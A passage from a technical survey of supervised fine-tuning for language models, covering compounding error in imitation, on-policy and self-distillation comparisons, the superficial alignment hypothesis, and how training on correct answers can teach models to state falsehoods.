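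The guarantee assumes that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher's policy. A small model that copies a much larger one may have no such setting. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can then compound as the response gets longer.

Suppose the best available student has a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the teacher. In some cases, SFT produces a student whose squared distance is on the order of $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the response length in tokens, no matter how many demonstrations it trains on. If the best student were at 0.0005, SFT on 200-token responses could produce one at around 0.1. In the worst cases, SFT learns nothing useful even though a good student exists. The loss is infinite if a student assigns zero probability to anything the teacher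 does, so training can reject a student that is otherwise excellent.

Rohatgi and colleagues then looked for a better objective. Smoothing the loss removes the very worst cases, but any loss that adds up separate terms for each token, including those used in DAgger-style training, can still amplify the error by a factor of order $H$. A statistical method called the $\rho$-estimator keeps this factor constant, which shows that the demonstrations contain enough information, but the optimisation it requires is impractical for real models. For a simplified class of language models with fixed internal features, they prove that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant as responses get longer, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

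Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested how much this assumption matters. They made a teacher by training a copy of the student's starting model with RL, which guarantees that the student can represent the teacher. On number puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, SFT on the teacher's responses brought the student up to the teacher's accuracy. Having the student write its own responses for the teacher to correct was no faster and gave no further gain. When they instead used SFT to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on responses from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95% of the school-level problems in the test, the student's accuracy stayed well below the teacher's.

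Length may have little to do with that shortfall. Zhang and colleagues prove that SFT can fail in the same way even when a response is a single action, so errors cannot compound. For example, a teacher might solve a problem in one step, while a small student can reach the answer only through ten intermediate steps. A ten-step solution would be ideal for the student, but the teacher writes one only once in a thousand responses. The number of demonstrations the student needs grows in proportion to the rarity of these solutions, even though the teacher is always right and the student could be too.

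A student can still perform well without matching its teacher's distribution, though, because much of what it fails to copy is wording and habit. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on responses from DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote answers that differed so much in length from its teacher's that the two distributions were at least 30% apart, on a scale where 100% means no overlap. Yet the two models' accuracy on competition problems differed by only 5.5 percentage points.

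### On-policy distillation

If the teacher is a language model, it never tires of correcting the student, and DAgger becomes practical. On-policy distillation applies the idea to text. One training step goes like this:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes, at every position, the probability it would have given to the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those positions, usually by reducing the KL divergence from student to teacher.
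4. The updated student writes new responses for the next step.

A common shortcut scores only the tokens the student wrote. Each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. Suppose a student is asked for the capital of Australia and writes "Sydney", a token to which the student gave a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.01. The score is −4.1, and the update makes "Sydney" much less probable. If the student continues, the teacher also supplies targets for the tokens after "Sydney", and these might correct the mistake. An SFT demonstration would contain that situation only if the teacher had made the same mistake.

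Developers who merge several specialists into one model don't all use this method. According to *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 were merged this way, while Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash were merged with plain SFT on responses written by the specialists. Xie and colleagues, at Apple and Duke University, set out to measure what the method's added complexity gains over plain SFT.

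Xie and colleagues took four models from the Qwen and Ministral families, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. They used RL to make specialists from each model, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, to combine the specialists' skills. One set of three specialists covered mathematics, instruction-following and database queries. The other covered household tasks in a text world, online shopping and database queries, all of which take many turns. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each of four training methods. The table shows their measure of success, recovery, which is the percentage of the specialists' improvement over the starting model that the student acquired, averaged over the four models.

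| Method | Who writes the training responses | Target at each token | Mixed skills | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | The teacher's token | 96.8 | 97.2 |
| Soft distillation | Teacher | The teacher's probabilities | 97.8 | 96.2 |
| Hybrid | Student, with the teacher's earlier turns as context | The teacher's probabilities | 97.1 | 96.1 |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probabilities | 97.4 | 97.5 |

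For each model, the best and worst methods differed by at most 4.6 percentage points, and no method was consistently best. On tasks outside the specialists' fields, on-policy distillation scored about one point higher than SFT on average.

The two methods differed much more in compute. On the mixed skills, training Qwen3-8B took 25.9 GPU-hours with SFT and 383 with on-policy distillation, 14.8 times as many. On the agent skills, the ratio was 23.1. Generating the student's responses took most of the extra time. These figures exclude the compute used to generate the teacher's responses for SFT, which developers can generate once and reuse in many training runs.

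Xie and colleagues also give a short proof of why SFT can keep up. Let $L$ be the amount by which the expected SFT loss, summed over a whole response, exceeds the teacher's entropy. The student's success rate can differ from the teacher's by at most $\sqrt{L/2}$. If $L$ is 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points, however long the response is. Each specialist was trained from the student's own starting model, so the student can represent it and $L$ can become small. The experiment therefore tests SFT under conditions where theory predicts it will do well.

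### Why published comparisons favoured on-policy training

Xie and colleagues repeated the SFT comparisons from four earlier studies that had reported large advantages for on-policy distillation. Those studies introduced Open-MOPD, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD. Xie and colleagues tuned the learning rates separately for SFT and on-policy distillation, and used only successful teacher responses for SFT. The scores below are percentages on each study's own tests.

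| Study and task | SFT, published | On-policy, published | SFT, repeated | On-policy, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD: mathematics, code and instructions | 25.7 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| SKD: school mathematics | 18.7 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 25.1 |
| TCOD: household tasks | 28.8 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 78.0 |
| ReOPD: harder mathematics | 45.0 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.7 |

On-policy distillation stayed ahead in all four studies, but the largest gap fell from 34 points to under 3. Some of the original SFT runs were at a clear disadvantage. The released SKD code included the prompt tokens in the SFT loss and used the same learning rate for both methods. In the TCOD comparison, the software's default formatting limited training to the last message of each episode, so Xie and colleagues trained on every action instead. For three of the four studies, they tuned on the same tests they reported, which could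 inflate both methods' scores. Some of their SFT runs also differed from the originals in the amount of data or training.

Their main experiment shows how sensitive SFT is to such choices. With Qwen3-8B, changing the learning rate alone moved SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 percentage points. Removing the teacher's failed attempts raised SFT's recovery by 6.5 to 7 points, compared with at most 1.6 points for the two methods in which the student writes the text. This makes sense because SFT copies whatever is in the data, including the failures, while the other two methods never use the teacher's failed attempts as text to copy.

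Other comparisons have confounded the direction of the KL divergence with the choice of who writes the responses. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) separates the two in experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. It reports that the teacher-to-student direction, which SFT uses, works well whoever writes the responses, while the student-to-teacher direction works much better when the student writes them. Student-written responses helped with harder variants of a number puzzle in both directions, but the benefit did not reliably survive a later round of RL.

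### When the teacher is lost in the student's text

SFT recovered more of the teachers' gains than on-policy distillation even when the teachers were much larger than the student. Xie and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter student on specialists with 8 billion parameters. SFT recovered 99.3% of the teachers' gains on the agent skills, compared with 73.3% for on-policy distillation, and 92.5% compared with 77.4% on the mixed skills. However, after the agent training, the student lost 14.8 points on unrelated tasks with SFT and only 3.3 with on-policy distillation. Developers who need only the new skill would choose SFT here, but they might not if they also need to preserve the model's other abilities.

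The weak results of on-policy distillation are less surprising given that the original argument for DAgger requires the expert's action in the student's situation to be worth imitating, a condition stated in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026). A human driver can steer back from the edge of the road, but a language model may do badly when it has to continue another model's muddled reasoning. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B competition problems together with the first half of a weaker model's attempt, and its accuracy fell from 61% to 29%. They did not test it on its own half-finished attempts, so some of the drop may come from the length of the text or the difficulty of starting midway. When they used RL to train the teacher to recover from such attempts, its accuracy from the halfway point rose to 50%, and the student it then taught improved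 from 31.5% to 35.3%.

In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had the student write its responses once, before training, and reused them throughout. This beat on-policy distillation, which continually refreshes the responses, for 14 of 17 pairs of teacher and student, by up to 13.6 percentage points, and trained up to 11.4 times faster. Refreshing the responses helped only when teacher and student already favoured mostly the same tokens. In the other pairs, the student's responses tended to grow longer and stranger as training went on, and the teacher's guidance worsened too.

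The student's original responses still made better training material than the teacher's on the two pairs where Zhao and colleagues compared them. The student seems to benefit from training on its own text, but constantly regenerating that text, which makes on-policy distillation so compute-intensive, often adds nothing.

### Where student-written responses help most

On-policy distillation has the largest advantage over SFT when a small expert teaches a bigger model. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares training on the teacher's responses with on-policy distillation for many combinations of model sizes, and on-policy distillation did better in all of them. The margin was under one point when teacher and student came from the same starting model, in line with the results of Xie and colleagues. It was 28.4 points in the most extreme case of a weak teacher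 and a strong student. Even one pass of SFT on the responses of a 0.5-billion-parameter expert before on-policy training lowered a 14-billion-parameter student's score by 19.4 points. This is probably because SFT teaches the student to write like the small model, including its weaknesses, while on-policy distillation uses the expert only to correct the student's own, better attempts.

This matters for alignment if people or weaker models have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But people can't provide a probability for every token, so they can't act as the teacher in on-policy distillation. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using the model as its own teacher. One copy gets only the prompt and writes a response. Another copy gets the prompt, a demonstration, and an instruction to answer in its own way.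 Training then moves the first copy's token probabilities towards the second's. This requires only an ordinary set of demonstrations, and no one has to score or correct anything.

The method depends on the second copy being a good teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a task where the model must choose the right software tool for a request. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples on its own and all of them when shown a demonstration. In the 50 demonstration-prompted responses they read, the reasoning was also sound. The prompted model stayed closer to the original model than an SFT-trained model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

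Shenfeld and colleagues tuned both their own method and the baselines, including SFT, which addresses part of the criticism of earlier studies. In one experiment, the model had to learn about natural disasters from 2025, after its training data ended. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly after self-distillation and 80% after SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the figures were 98% and 80%.

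The difference was larger with Olmo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before it answers. The demonstrations were medical answers without any reasoning. SFT on them lowered the model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by almost a third, because the model copied the demonstrations' brevity along with their content. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%, and the responses kept most of their length.

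To find out whether the improvement came from the better teacher or from the student's own responses, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students on fixed responses from the same teacher. On the tool task, these students did better than those trained with SFT on the original demonstrations, but worse than those trained on their own responses. This seems to conflict with the near-equal results of Xie and colleagues, but the teachers differ. Shenfeld and colleagues' teacher is given the answer, so it can write things that a student without the answer can't predict. The student therefore can't fully match its teacher, even though they share the same parameters.

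Self-distillation took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. It also needs a model that can learn well from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it beat SFT by seven points with the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and by four points with the 7-billion version, but it did worse than SFT with the 3-billion version. Some students picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from a teacher that was given a text, although the students were not.

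Shenfeld and colleagues found it hard to use self-distillation for large changes in behaviour, such as getting a model that answers directly to reason step by step first. Turning a base model into an assistant is also a large change, so self-distillation looks better suited to adding skills and knowledge to an existing assistant than to replacing the first round of SFT.

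## Does supervised fine-tuning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Whether SFT adds abilities or brings out existing ones affects how many demonstrations developers should collect and how much a better base model would help. It also matters for safety, because if a base model already has a dangerous ability, someone could bring it out with a small dataset.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

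*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) argued that SFT mostly brings out existing abilities. Its superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue text as a forum quarrel, an exam paper or a patient expert's reply, and on this view SFT only has to make it write like the expert.

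If fine-tuning brings out abilities a model already has, a small dataset should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 demonstrations, without any preference training, and called the result LIMA. They took 750 of the demonstrations from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They varied the prompts as much as they could but kept all the responses in the style of a helpful assistant.

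Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of the leading models of April 2023. They preferred LIMA's response, or saw no clear difference, in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude and 58% with Google's Bard. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations. These results are impressive for so little data, although the workers still preferred GPT-4's response in 57% of cases.

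Further tests supported the same conclusion. Training a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of its replies, while filtering the examples for quality raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 single exchanges raised the share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples are unlikely to teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, so pretraining had probably supplied most of that ability.

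LIMA did less well at refusing harmful requests. A few examples had given it the tone of an assistant but not a reliable sense of when to refuse. Thirteen of the demonstrations showed a full or partial refusal of a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave dosing advice.

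### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis by comparing the predictions of base and tuned models. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained with SFT and human preferences, answered 1,000 prompts. At every position in its answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Results were similar for two other pairs of models in which the tuned model had been trained with SFT only.

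The tokens that the base model ranked low mostly expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot". For words that carried the facts of an answer, the base model's top-ranked token was usually the same as the tuned model's. The two models' predictions also differed less later in an answer.

These figures partly reflect the method, because the base model always continued from the chat model's words. After an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", the most likely continuation is an answer. A small share of tokens can also make a large difference to behaviour. About 8% of the tokens fell outside the base model's top three, or 16 tokens in a 200-token response, and if one of them is "cannot", it may determine whether the model helps with a crime.

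If SFT mainly changes how an answer starts and sounds, a good prompt might do the same job. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, with general instructions and three example exchanges, and called the method URIAL. On their own test, where GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored responses from 1 to 5, Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, while its official SFT version averaged 4.44. The base Llama 2 70B with the prompt also scored slightly higher than its chat version, but Llama 2 7B scored slightly lower than its own. For the 7B model, the prompt raised the safety score from 1.57 to 4.29. One of the examples responded to a question about torturing a friend who had stolen money, and the base model evidently needed little more than this to handle other harmful requests carefully.

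Prompting did less well on MT-Bench, a more established test that asks a question and then a follow-up, and scores each reply out of ten. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 8B prompted with URIAL scored 6.84 on the first question and 4.65 on the follow-up, while Meta's official assistant scored 8.29 and 7.42. Meta's assistant was trained on far more data, so the paper also compares prompting and SFT using equal numbers of good examples, from 3 to 4,000. The two were almost level on first questions, but SFT was clearly better on follow-ups.

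Even Lin and colleagues thought that mathematics, coding and agent work might need fine-tuning. Their test consisted mostly of everyday requests, and a base model's training data contains many good answers to those. Problems where a fluent answer can be wrong are a harder test of the hypothesis.

### More demonstrations, better reasoning

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of demonstrations for mathematics, coding, instruction-following and questions that take several steps to answer. If a small set were enough, accuracy would soon have levelled off. Instead it followed a power law,

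$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of demonstrations and $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 5, for example, doubling the accuracy would take 32 times as many demonstrations. Each further gain costs more than the last, but the gains continue.

To see what was improving, they had GPT-4o sort the errors Llama 3 8B made after training on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full dataset. Formatting errors had largely leveled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the data grew.

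They also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and, separately, on 1,000 solved problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The LIMA version answered 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems correctly, and the GSM8K version answered 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given the judging instructions from the LIMA study, rated the LIMA version's responses better 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version's better 0.24% of the time. This casts doubt on the original evidence for the hypothesis, because a comparison that so heavily rewards pleasant, well-organised answers would make 1,000 demonstrations look sufficient even if they weren't.

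The steady improvement doesn't prove that SFT created new reasoning ability. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to apply their existing abilities more effectively. A base model that reasons correctly only occasionally would also improve steadily as training made it more consistent. Li and colleagues' experiments with different losses give some support to this reading, since one of their models learned mathematics best from the tokens to which it already assigned the highest probability. The steady improvement does rule out the idea that a few hundred demonstrations are enough to bring out such an ability in full.

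### What small models learned from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek provided a much larger test when it fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 outputs from its reasoning model R1, with no RL afterwards (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The table gives some of the scores, in per cent. AIME is the American school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

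| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT on R1's outputs | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT on R1's outputs | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, SFT on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, RL alone | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek built the 7-billion-parameter student on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model whose AIME score fell from 6.7% to 2.5% when Wu and colleagues gave it ordinary SFT. The test settings may have differed, but hardly enough to explain why DeepSeek's student scored 55.5%. So the same kind of training on the same model can hurt performance or greatly improve it, depending on the demonstrations. Later students, including the 8-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues examined, have come even closer to their teachers.

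A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the students learned a format, namely R1's habit of writing at length, checking its steps, and trying another approach when one fails. A model that knows plenty of algebra but always answers immediately might improve a lot just by working this way. The smallest student's uneven results fit this explanation. It scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but well below it on the science questions, where careful working can't make up for missing knowledge.

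But the 32-billion-parameter model was less successful at finding this way of working by itself. After DeepSeek trained it with more than 10,000 steps of RL, it reached 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% after SFT on R1's outputs. RL can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes writes, while demonstrations can show it solutions it would almost never have tried. Learning such a method adds to the model's abilities in any practical sense, even if the parts were there before. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), which compares models token by token, likewise concludes that reasoning abilities may be less superficial than earlier work had suggested.

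### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Much of this disagreement comes from words such as "ability" and "format", which the original hypothesis leaves undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with something measurable, the length of a computer program. Let $T$ be a task, such as solving school mathematics problems, and $\delta$ a target score. The task's complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. If the program may also use a model with parameters $\theta$, the definition becomes

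$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is program $P$ with access to the model. A program that solved 90% of the problems from scratch would have to handle English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. With a good language model to call on, it might need only a few lines. In this framework, the superficial alignment hypothesis says that many tasks that would otherwise need very long programs need only short ones once a pretrained model is available.

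No one can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program, which contained either a prompt with examples, demonstrations for fine-tuning the model, or a small set of extra parameters to add to it. They didn't count the model itself or standard software libraries toward the length.

To keep the programs short, they used the model to compress the prompts and demonstrations. A token with probability $p$ then takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the SFT loss with a different base for the logarithm. The earlier response "It's Canberra", to which the model gave a probability of 0.09, would take about 3.5 bits. Demonstrations therefore take fewer bits to store when the model already assigns them a high probability.

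The programs were very short. Without adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, as much data as 90 words of plain text) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. For Olmo 3 7B, 3,992 bits raised a standard measure of English-to-French translation quality from 22.6 to 34.4.

Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of a small image file, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. A little information can raise a model's accuracy substantially, but reaching the highest accuracy requires far more, which fits the results of Raghavendra and colleagues.

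Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after full post-training, which included SFT. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little further difference. The base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. Post-training for both models included training data for GSM8K, which may explain part of the improvement.

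This definition makes the hypothesis clear but changes its meaning. A short program isn't necessarily about format. A single sentence could teach a model a trick for checking its arithmetic, and the measure would count that as superficial because the sentence is short. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also set no limit on how long a program can be before the adaptation stops being superficial. They measure how much information a model still needs to do a task, and they suggest using the same idea to judge whether releasing a model's parameters would make a harmful task much easier.

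### What changes inside the model

A transformer processes each token through a stack of layers, and the last layers are the closest to its choice of the next token. If SFT only changed how answers are presented, it might be expected to change mainly those last layers. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, the similarity between the two versions' internal representations stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56, on a scale where 1 means the same structure, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. When the researchers fine-tuned models themselves, the final layers' parameters also changed the most.

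However, the layers that changed most were not the best ones to train. The researchers divided OLMo 2 7B into five blocks and trained a small number of added parameters in selected blocks. Putting them only in the second block gave a score of 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% when they were spread over every layer. In the 1-billion-parameter model, putting them only in the last block gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. Learning to solve these problems apparently took more than a change near the output. The 7-billion-parameter comparison uses the best of several arrangements, so it somewhat exaggerates the advantage. The corresponding gain for the 32-billion-parameter model was only three points.

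Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, studied one small model, Gemma 3 1B, which had already been instruction-tuned. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on language inference, school mathematics, refusals and software tool use. In the three layers examined, each copy's internal activity had a similarity of at least 0.96 to the original model's. Chopra then analysed the activity with sparse autoencoders, networks that break it down into thousands of features, such as one that responds to computer code. In a late layer, the similarity between the copies' features and the original's fell as low as 0.56.

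Some of the disrupted features had no obvious connection to the training. Code-related features were the largest disrupted group in the late layer after training on mathematics, and also after training on language inference. SFT may be less precise than the small overall change suggests. But the autoencoders come from the original model, so they may describe a fine-tuned copy less well, which could account for part of the difference.

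Chopra also reports that training on refusals, unlike the other three tasks, disrupted more features in an early layer than in a late one. If this held generally, it would mean that safety training works differently from other SFT. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from three unusual directions of change in the early layer and one in the late layer of the same small model. Neither study settles whether SFT adds abilities, because the size of an internal change does not reliably indicate whether it alters the substance of an answer or only its wording.

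### Copying the style without the accuracy

In early 2023, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its responses. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and answers that users and researchers had made public.

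Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as at least equal to ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and coding, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more ChatGPT data didn't.

One example shows how the workers could be misled. When asked how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on another, both ChatGPT and the student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the student's was wrong throughout. The student had learned to imitate the form of an expert's answer, so a reader who didn't know the subject would probably not have noticed the errors.

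The loss helps explain why the student model learns the layout of answers more readily than the facts in them. Every answer in the data has much the same layout, so each demonstration reinforces it, while a particular fact may appear only once. Demonstrations that contain facts the model doesn't know can even train it to make things up.

Imitation worked much better when Gudibande and colleagues narrowed the goal. They trained a model only on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated to resemble those in Natural Questions, a test of Wikipedia facts. The model's accuracy on the test rose substantially, approaching ChatGPT's. DeepSeek's student models succeeded under similar conditions, with most of their training data devoted to reasoning. They also started from stronger base models and were trained on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. A student model can apply a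 problem-solving method to new problems, but it can't infer unfamiliar facts from the format of an answer.

### The version that survives

A small set of demonstrations is enough for tone, layout and everyday questions, but in mathematics and other work with many steps, accuracy keeps rising over thousands of examples. The stronger claim, that SFT teaches only format, is true only if "format" includes the way R1 checks its work and starts again, which makes the term too broad to be very informative.

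The weaker claim that pretraining determines which abilities a model can reach with little further information still holds. SFT works best when it combines and strengthens abilities the model partly has. With enough demonstrations from a good teacher, it can produce a skill that the base model would almost never have shown. But the style of a competent assistant is usually the easiest part to learn and the first to appear, so a model that sounds careful and well informed after SFT may be neither.

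## Why can training on correct answers make a model state falsehoods?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts, which researchers call hallucination. Errors in the training data are one cause, but correct demonstrations can also encourage it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk, and the news site The Decoder reported two of his examples. One demonstration gives the genre of *Star Wars* as science fiction. The model already learned this in pretraining, so the demonstration reinforces answering from what it has learned. Another correctly names *Solo* as the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the film never came up in pretraining, this demonstration teaches the model to give answers it has no basis for.

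Goldberg (2023) set out the argument at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. When the model doesn't know a demonstrated answer, it may memorise that answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may learn the only general lesson available, which is to produce whatever looks like an answer. Demonstration writers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

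### Right one time in ten

Suppose a teacher correctly answers questions about when various people were born. For obscure people, the student can narrow the date down to ten years but has no reason to prefer any of them. In the demonstrations, a year always follows such a question. Let $r$ be the probability that the student gives to "I don't know" when asked about someone new. It divides the rest equally among the ten years, so its expected loss on the teacher's answer is

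$$-\log\frac{1-r}{10} = \log 10 - \log(1-r)$$

The student's loss is 2.30 if it never says "I don't know" and 3.00 if it says so half the time. Any hedging raises the loss because the teacher never hedged. The student therefore imitates the teacher best by naming one of the ten years in the same confident tone, and it will be right one time in ten.

The student's probabilities are accurate, since it gives each of the ten years a 10% probability and each is right 10% of the time. But the user sees only one year, stated as a fact. Always picking the most probable answer wouldn't help, because all ten are equally probable.

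### Whose "I don't know"?

When an honest teacher says "I don't know", the answer reflects the limits of the teacher's knowledge, not the student's. Suppose the teacher knows the birth years of 80 of 100 people, and the student knows 30 of those 80. Of the 70 people the student doesn't know, the teacher gives a year for 50 and says "I don't know" for 20. If the student can't tell these two groups apart, it will learn to name a year for an unfamiliar person 71% of the time. If the demonstrations had said "I don't know" for all 70, the student could have learned to say it whenever it didn't know.

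Goldberg expected that models trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to make up facts when those answers relied on knowledge the models lacked, and might also learn to withhold knowledge that ChatGPT lacked.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, used trivia questions and Llama 2 7B to test the importance of matching training answers to what the model knows. They measured each question's familiarity by sampling 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones. They then trained one copy of the model to say "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and another to say it equally often but to randomly chosen questions. On new questions, the first copy said "I don't know" more often as the questions became less familiar, while the second copy's use of the phrase did not depend on familiarity.

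Kang and colleagues found the same kind of copying in a multiple-choice test. They selected the training data so that the right answer to an unfamiliar question was B half the time and C the other half. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was. When a model can't answer a question, it apparently reproduces the responses it saw in training for other questions it couldn't answer.

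Schulman thought that demonstrations could teach a model how to express uncertainty, but that it would need RL to learn when to do so. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) describes a dataset built around the questions that one assistant could and could not answer. After training on it, the assistant declined most of the questions it could not answer. This suggests that SFT can also teach a model, to some extent, when to express uncertainty, if developers first find out what the model knows.

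### Treating a guess as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, had already described a more general problem, which arises whenever an expert can see something that its imitator can't. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on a record of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew.

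The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If the model then has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random. But it now predicts with certainty that this box holds the prize, because every opened box in the record did. With $\theta$ for the box that holds the prize and $a$ for the box opened, the two relevant probabilities are

$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1 \qquad P(\theta = a \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

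The first is correct when the expert chooses, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. The second is correct when the model chooses, which is what $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means, because a random choice reveals nothing about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call the model's mistake a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model would have to learn only from the results of its actions and not from having taken them.

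The same thing can happen in text. Once a model has guessed that someone was born in 1931, it predicts the next tokens from text that includes that year. In the demonstrations, a stated birth year was good evidence about the person because the teacher knew it. The model may therefore use its own guess as a premise and state that she was 30 in 1961.

Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) applied similar reasoning to how often language models ask for information. A well-informed teacher seldom needs to ask. A student that copies the teacher will ask just as seldom, so it will guess what it doesn't know and act as if it had been told. Gao points out that the teacher's advantage doesn't have to be knowledge of a fact. If the teacher is better at mental arithmetic, the student will learn to use a calculator too rarely.

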